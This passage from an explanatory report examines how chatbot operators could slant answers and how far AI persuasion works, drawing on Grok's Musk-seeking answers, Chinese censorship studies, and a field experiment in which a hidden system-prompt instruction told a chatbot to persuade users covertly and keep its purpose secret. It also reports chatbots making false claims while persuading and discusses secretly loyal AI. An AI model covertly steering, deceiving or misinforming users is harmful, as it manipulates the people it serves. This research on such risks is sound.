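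Musk's views can also affect Grok without any instruction to follow them. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 that July, Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. It did the same for some questions about abortion and immigration, and The Decoder (2025) found no official instruction to do so.

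xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and promised to fix the model itself. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that an owner can influence a chatbot's answers without asking anyone to change them.

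In November, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly and claimed he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions users had designed to produce absurd answers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Readers cannot tell from the posts alone whether he was right.

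### Answers that a state requires

In China, the state limits what chatbots may say. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

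In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Some answers were misleading, which is worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models that Pan and Xu scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The restrictions could also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused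 to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu looked for explanations other than the rules. Asking in English helped much less than it should have if the Chinese training data lacked the facts. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was far smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the cause isn't Chinese companies making more cautious or less capable models in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least often, though this might be because it came out of a university. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals, and several of the models they tested date from 2023.

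In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, most of them newer, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, so the same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help someone express an opinion, even when the organising would support the government. General caution cannot easily explain this pattern, which resembles what earlier researchers found in the censorship of Chinese social media.

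In another test, Liu and colleagues used harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The comparison within each model is therefore much stronger evidence than the comparison between countries.

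China's rules make it fairly clear what the state wants, and the tests show that the models behave accordingly. The rules' influence on any one answer can still only be inferred, because the companies do not publish their internal instructions. Running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model avoids a filter on the company's own service, but not a refusal the model learned in training.

A state can influence chatbots whose operators it does not control. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) links state media in the training data to more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when people ask in Chinese. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed this kind of difference, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. A slanted answer therefore does not by itself show that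 the operator intended the slant.

### Who would do it, and why

An owner with political aims has the most obvious motive to change what a chatbot tells everyone. Musk has made some of his intentions public, and some people may choose Grok because they like its politics. But xAI also advertises Grok as committed to "political neutrality", which misleads anyone who believes it.

A company might slant its chatbot's answers to protect itself from regulation rather than to help a political party. Suppose a parliament is debating whether to make operators liable for harmful advice, and millions of people ask a chatbot about the bill. The chatbot could start with the cost to small businesses and mention injured users only at the end, without saying anything false. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that such a bias could also arise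 because nobody had checked whether training favoured the company's interests.

Insiders might act on their own, as xAI said they had in February and May 2025. Either xAI's controls were so weak that one person could change what Grok told everyone, or the company blamed an employee for someone else's decision.

Governments can influence chatbots' answers through laws, as China does, or by promising contracts and threatening unfavourable rules. A company that depends on a government's goodwill might soften its chatbot's answers without an explicit demand, which would leave investigators little evidence.

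### The argument about concentrated power

80,000 Hours presents chatbots as one part of a larger danger. At present, anyone who wants to run a huge company or seize a government needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. If AI could do most of their work, a small group might no longer need them. The group could then take over institutions directly or become rich enough to ignore them. It could also use "epistemic interference", making it harder for others to understand what is happening and organise against the group.

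In an invented scenario set in 2032, the leading AI company wants to merge with a rival. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, but most of the advisers run on the two companies' models and argue persuasively that it would be good for the country. 80,000 Hours also worries about AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or a small group, a loyalty that outsiders might find very hard to detect.

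An operator would not need such advanced AI to interfere in an election. Margins of less than 3% have decided some American states in recent presidential elections. A few insiders, or a politician with power over the company, could wait until a model had passed its pre-release tests and then slant its answers only for users in those states. If the slant was discovered after the vote, the result would be very hard to reverse. The plan would fail if covert steering changed too few votes, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found little effect. The plan would also require secrecy and a strong enough motive.

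Secrecy depends partly on how many people know about the plan. Suppose each of them independently has a 2% chance of exposing it in any month.

chance that 5 people keep the secret for six months = 0.98^30 ≈ 55%

chance that 50 people keep it for six months = 0.98^300 ≈ 0.2%

The 2% is invented, but the comparison shows why a system prompt that one or two people can edit is more worrying than a training run that involves a whole team. Users could also expose the plan. They found Grok's South Africa instruction within hours, but it was very crude and the replies were public. They noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it could appear in any conversation. A slant on one candidate would appear far less often, since few conversations are about elections. We also can't tell from the known cases how often operators keep a slant secret, because those cases include only the slants that were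 discovered.

The assumption about motive is weaker for a company than for an individual. A large operator has customers in every party and must deal with whoever wins, so secretly backing one candidate would be a serious risk. An owner who can afford to lose customers, or an employee who would not bear the losses, might still take it. A company would be more tempted to bias answers in its own favour. That could help it whichever party was in power, and staff might sincerely believe that the favourable answers were correct.

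Rivalry between operators also limits the danger. ChatGPT and Gemini already receive most American prompts, so the scenario's assumption of two dominant companies is plausible. But OpenAI and Google would have little reason to support the same candidate. They would be more likely to oppose the same law if it threatened both.

80,000 Hours concedes that epistemic interference is the least studied part of its argument and probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power by itself. It also warns that some remedies could backfire. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for an owner to misuse a chatbot, but might make it easier for officials to do so.

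## How far does an open argument with a chatbot change minds?

An operator could have its chatbot argue openly for a policy instead of steering users covertly. Nearly all the evidence on chatbot persuasion concerns open argument, as Velez and colleagues point out, and most of it comes from one type of experiment.

Researchers pay people through a survey website and assign each of them a topic, such as whether Britain should raise a certain tax. Everyone rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. The others form a control group and usually chat about something uncontroversial. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, usually given in points rather than standard deviations.

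Chance decides who hears the argument, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation. An average effect of ten points might mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that a tenth of the group went from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Some researchers therefore also count the people who cross from opposing a policy to supporting it.

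### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study of this kind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, so either the back-and-forth or the extra length made the conversations more persuasive.

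The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the shift.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with its older version | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
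| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, shifted it by 10.5 and 9.1.

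To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the copy picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the study, post-training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%. But training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations achieved almost nothing.

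This is the main evidence that a small tuned model can match a large one, but the small model only wrote the replies, and a version of GPT-4o chose among them. Someone copying the method would need a capable model to choose the replies, as well as tens of thousands of conversations in which the change of opinion had been measured.

Personal information increased persuasion by at most one point, which is surprising given how much of the worry about chatbots concerns tailored messages. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, party and education. Even a chatbot without this information can respond to what someone types, which may leave little for a profile to add. The study did not test what an operator could do with years of someone's chats, which reveal much more than nine facts.

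### True and false claims

The most effective instruction told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Models given this instruction shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

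Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is how many checkable claims the chatbot fits into a conversation, such as "rents rose by 9% last year" as opposed to "renters deserve better". Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the eight kinds of instruction, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few kinds, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.99.

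Conversations with more claims also contained more false ones. The researchers' fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, 25 claims would include about 10 false ones, and 10 claims would include about 2.

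The falsehoods themselves don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the British government institute where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model may run out of solid facts and use weaker ones. If so, an operator that trained its chatbot only to win arguments could misinform people without intending to.

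The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

Later work casts some doubt on the explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans and found that telling the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by calling a politician, were much more persuasive.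 But a chatbot may suggest a phone call only once the user has started to agree, so this correlation may be weak evidence of what changes minds.

### Chatbots against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on claim density. The study matched British participants with either a human or one of several leading models, without telling them which. The table shows how many points opinions shifted, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

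| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even then, no debater did better than the AI average.

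The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Slowing the AI also shortened its replies, so the test can't fully separate the effect of fewer facts from the effect of fewer words. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. This fits the claim-density explanation fairly well. Participants were also bad at noticing errors, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

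The contest favored the machines in some ways, because it took place entirely in text, between strangers, and people could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited. A canvasser might do better in person. But chatbot services normally use text, and their operators don't have to make the model write slowly.

Newer models were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which earlier models only matched. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised the share of people supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 14 and 6. The 6 is an adjusted result from an earlier experiment, because a technical fault replaced the new video with a blank page. The videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so part of the chatbots' lead may be due to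 people spending more time on the subject.

In the later of their two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 19% of people across the line, GPT-5 16%, Gemini 3 15% and Grok 4 12%. The models ranked in much the same order on both issues. Claude was about 1.6 times as persuasive as Grok, a small difference compared with the gaps in audience size between the big services. The companies' safeguards hardly interfered, and the researchers report only one conversation across the two experiments in which a model declined to argue its assigned side.

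### Votes, petitions and donations

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, larger than that of an average political advertisement. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10.

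When the researchers asked people how they would vote that day, about one in 25 Americans had switched, as had about one in ten Canadians and Poles. These are stated intentions, not votes. The effect reached double figures on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people would have had firm views. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts. David Rand, a senior author, thinks the models were probably reproducing errors that are more common in right-leaning material online.

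People may change their opinion without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

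Telling the model to use facts was the best or nearly the best technique for changing opinions, but the worst for getting signatures. It still increased signatures by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of techniques. The researchers found no correlation between a technique's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but all eight techniques produced similar numbers of signatures, so a modest correlation would have been hard to detect.

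Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator trying to help one side might therefore gain more by getting that side's supporters to act than by converting its opponents. Zittrain feared Facebook could do this with reminders to vote.

Chatbots can also raise money. In the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are both easy, so a chatbot might not persuade people as readily to do something harder.

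### How long the effect lasts

Much of the change fades within weeks. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third remained in the American part of the study by Lin and colleagues.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remaining effect that could easily be due to chance. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

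The remaining 1.9 points are evidence against the common objection that participants only say what they think the researchers want to hear, since such politeness would be unlikely to last for months. But anyone hoping to swing an election with a single conversation would need to hold it shortly before the vote. An operator could repeat the argument, because it reaches its users far more often than a canvasser reaches voters. These experiments did not test whether repetition makes open arguments more persuasive or just annoying.

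### Warnings and suspicion

People resist a chatbot's arguments more when they think it is biased against their political party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

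Without that message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.84 SD. With it, agreement fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share who gave up the belief entirely was 34% without the message and 22% with it. Participants who had seen the message wrote more and argued back.

A general warning may work even better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short written warning before the conversation that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%) and did not significantly lower trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no further difference.

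When the researchers pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warning prevented a shift of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade does not make people immune either. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew this and still shifted their views.

An operator that wanted to persuade people would have no reason to display such a warning, but schools, newspapers and rival companies could spread one. Suspicion could also grow without a warning. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, and a public scandal about slanted answers would probably change that. The same suspicion would make a chatbot worse at correcting false beliefs. When participants distrusted ChatGPT, they were less persuaded of the economists'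 view.

### Paid conversations and ordinary ones

Random assignment makes these experiments good at measuring how much the argument changes the views of people who hear it, but they cannot show how many would hear it without being paid.

Outside a survey, users can change the subject or close the app if a chatbot gives them an unwanted lecture on tax. Those who stay may also hear the opposite case from friends, newspapers or another chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues say exposure is perhaps the most important constraint on their results, because the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and people may rarely choose to have them. In the contest with human experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

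In March 2026, Joshua Kalla and his co-authors concluded from their survey experiments that the persuasiveness of the newest models was a potential threat to democratic societies. By November, Kalla, Velez and colleagues had concluded that such experiments probably overstate the risk, because one open conversation about a basic income had moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion had moved it by 0.034.

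## How far does hidden persuasion work in ordinary use?

Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion on a chatbot they built and ran through the summer of 2026. People used it for their own purposes for weeks, so the experiment is much closer than a survey to what a dishonest operator could do.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In June and July the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks the chatbot had no political goal. The researchers paid participants small sums to use it for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would be familiar with it before it tried to persuade them of anything. On 4 August they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

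| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Short chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the user's view of universal basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose this subject to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have some interest in it. Sam Altman, for example, chairs a non-profit that studies a basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

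The hidden instruction, added to the system prompt, told the chatbot to watch for a natural opening, explain what a basic income is, and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked how to cover the rent between jobs might get ordinary advice on budgeting, followed by a remark that regular payments to everyone would make such gaps easier to survive. A supporter of the policy would get a remark about its cost instead. If no opening came up, the chatbot was not to raise the subject.

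At the end, everyone rated three statements about a basic income on five-point scales. The overt group then had its one argument while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone rated the statements again.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on the five-point scale (0.034 SD), compared with 0.49 points (0.36 SD) for one open conversation. The hidden effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from no effect, with a 95% range from about zero to 0.069 SD. It passed the test that the researchers had registered in advance, which was only for movement towards the chatbot's side, but it was not detectable in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment.

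### Few openings and weak remarks

The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested topics about money and the economy to its home page. The share of the covert group who had seen a mention almost doubled in the remaining three weeks, to 60%. The researchers estimate that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

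In some of the mentions, the chatbot barely argued for its assigned side. When it had to oppose a basic income, it often described the policy's benefits before expressing any doubt. It also brought up the policy less often when opposing it, in an average of 1.8 conversations per person compared with 3.0 when supporting it. Under a stricter count that required the chatbot to argue its assigned side, only 44% of the covert group had at least one persuasive conversation.

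To estimate the effect on the people who did have one, the researchers divided the effect on the whole group by the share reached:

effect on people reached = effect on everyone ÷ extra share of people reached

Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD. The researchers calculated 0.068 SD from unrounded numbers, with a range from zero to 0.136. The calculation assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through persuasive conversations.

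The people the hidden message reached moved about a fifth as far as the roughly 0.36 SD seen after an open argument, so a lack of openings doesn't fully explain the weak result. The tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion breaks down into a factor of about two for people the message never reached and a factor of about five for the weakness of the message. That weakness isn't surprising, since the sentences about a basic income came to a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation and 212 in the open one, and the user had come to talk about something else.

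The researchers also replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added, to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both averages are very small, so the comparison doesn't show what twenty such conversations would do.

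Forgetting may explain part of the gap. Among people who had given the chatbot a natural opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those it reached. That is about two-fifths of the effect of the open argument. The researchers picked out this group afterwards, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. Still, survey experiments have also found that such effects fade, and the result suggests that an operator's remarks would have the most effect in the last days before a vote.

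### When the user brings up the subject

A hidden instruction had much more influence in a smaller test on the same platform. In late July, before the main experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to tell half of the participants that social media is good for mental health and to give the other half a balanced account. Both instructions applied only when participants brought up social media, which the researchers paid them to do. In the one-sided version, the researchers also told the chatbot not to mention harms unless asked, to steer web searches towards favourable evidence and to keep its purpose secret.

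This moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about five times as much as eight weeks of remarks about a basic income. About 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. Nine weeks after the instruction ended, the effect was 0.03 SD, which could be chance. The change in people's impression of the science lasted longer. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the first survey.

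The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and paid participants may read more attentively than someone with a passing question. But the test is a better model of an operator that answers users' questions and leaves out the best argument on one side. The chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up politics, and it can use the whole answer to persuade. On this evidence, an operator would gain more by slanting answers to political questions users already ask than by slipping politics into conversations about rent.

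### How often people ask about politics

People ask chatbots very little about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including those of people seeking help with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. The shares were similarly small in the experiment's logs. Over the eight weeks, 0.7% of conversations were about the midterm elections, 0.7% about the war in Iran, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

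*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis published by the newsletter Free Systems, used Anthropic's data from April and May. It put politics at about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Its political category is much narrower than the one behind Anthropic's 5.75% figure. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The analysis also compared eight states that held primary elections in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share by about 20%.

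General elections increase the share of conversations about politics far more. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was about ten times the share in September. An operator that wanted to influence a vote would have most of its opportunities close to the vote, when the effect on voters would have the least time to fade.

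Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or making the choice when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a July story in *The New York Times* about people around the country who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out.

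Voters often know little about these contests, and both the search-ranking experiments and the survey experiments found larger effects on unfamiliar subjects. Velez and colleagues argue, by contrast, that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. Both can be true of the same person, since someone with a firm choice for governor may never have heard of the judges further down the ballot.

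A tiny share of a huge service can still be a lot of people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day in the United States (an invented number) and one in 10,000 included a request for a voting choice, it would get 10,000 such requests a day. At Claude's Election Day rate, 5 million of that day's conversations would be about elections or voting. These are only rough guides, because ChatGPT's users may ask about politics more or less often than Claude's. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a former adviser to Facebook recalls that its executives used to say political content was only about 6% of what users saw. This was true and important, but it did little to reassure people who thought that even a small share of Facebook's content could affect an election.

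### What a one-point shift would mean in votes

Velez and colleagues also treated one of their three statements, on payments of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot measure. They counted everyone who supported the payments as a vote in favour and everyone else as a vote against. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point towards the chatbot's side, with a 95% range from 1.6 points away from it to 3.7 points towards it. The open argument shifted the vote by 21 points, with a range from 17 to 25.

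If voters used ChatGPT at the 44% rate that Pew found among American adults, a state with 5.7 million voters would have about 2.5 million who use it.

best estimate = 2,500,000 × 1% = 25,000 votes

low end = 2,500,000 × −1.6% = −40,000 votes

high end = 2,500,000 × 3.7% = 92,500 votes

An operator that tried this could end up anywhere between losing 40,000 votes and gaining 92,500. The range is so wide partly because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how strongly people agree. The combined rating of all three statements is more precise. If opinions follow a bell curve and the vote is nearly even, as in the example of the proposed tax, a shift of 0.034 SD would gain the operator about 34,000 votes, with a range from roughly zero to 69,000. A backfire therefore looks unlikely, but the operator might still gain almost nothing.

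When 25,000 people switch sides, the margin changes by 50,000 votes, because one side loses each vote the other gains. That is about 0.9% of 5.7 million votes, enough to decide a very close race.

The estimate is probably too high for an operator that backs one side. In the experiment, the chatbot was told to argue against the view of everyone in the covert group except the 7% who started out neutral. An operator would have to make many of its remarks to people who already agreed with it. If half of the 2.5 million did, 1.25 million would be left to convert, and the best estimate would fall to 12,500 votes. The remarks might make some of those who already agreed more likely to vote, but the experiment did not test that. People also usually hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their opinion of a basic income.

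### What users noticed

Hidden persuasion seems to have put some people off the chatbot. The covert group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more likely to find it biased. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. The operator would have annoyed its users more than it persuaded them, since these 0.11 SD differences are about three times the change in their opinion of a basic income.

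These findings only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers added the questions late in the experiment. Participants had also agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information, so they may have been more suspicious than ordinary users. People in the covert group said they trusted the chatbot as much as the others did, and they sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave participants a reason to keep using it.

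Open argument was far more obvious. People whose chatbot argued openly were 1.55 SD more likely to think that it was trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn. An operator who made a message more forceful would therefore probably persuade more of the people who saw it, but the message would also be easier to notice.

### The case against alarm and the replies to it

Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the effects of AI on society, had expected real-world influence to be much weaker than the survey results. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he accepted that chatbots are persuasive once a conversation has started, but called this the "easy" part. He argued in September that the hard parts are getting people's attention and then shifting a view they already hold.

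The experiment suggests that the need for attention limits operators much as it limits campaigns and foreign governments, even though operators already have hundreds of millions of users. People averaged about eight conversations a week with the chatbot, but few of those conversations offered a natural opening to mention a basic income.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat expert human persuaders in experiments, the models' influence should be visible in the world. Tadepalli finds no evidence of it. This is a fair reason for calm about campaigns, but a weaker one about operators. Renting a model doesn't give a campaign access to the private conversations of ChatGPT's users, and if an operator did steer those conversations successfully, the public might see very little sign of it.

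The experiment by Velez and colleagues may understate what a determined operator could do, because it covered only one issue. However, the researchers chose an issue on which views should be easier to shift, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects. An operator could push all its answers slightly to the left or right. Someone whose conversations never led to basic income might still get a slanted answer about crime, taxes or schools, and the effects might add up. But this would also give outside auditors many more chances to catch the slant.

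The researchers instructed the model to persuade but did not train it to. In the survey experiments, such training made models up to 51% more persuasive. If that gain carried over in full, the hidden effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. Training could matter more if it taught the model to find better openings, but nobody has tested that. The main experiment also left out biased web sources. The social media test included them, but the researchers didn't separate the effect of these sources from that of one-sided answers.

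The researchers deliberately kept the wording restrained, and their software deleted some closing paragraphs in which the chatbot had forced the subject into its reply. An operator could be pushier, though users might not like the result. The researchers generated new replies to 437 real opening messages using the instruction to argue openly. A program trained to predict which answers people prefer scored these replies 0.41 SD lower than the original ones, in which the persuasion was hidden. The drop came entirely from the replies that brought up a basic income.

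Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may use a chatbot. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, but they were too imprecise to rule out a slow rise to 0.034 SD. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the study ended, but they cancelled it because the effect was so small. We therefore don't know whether the effect lasted.

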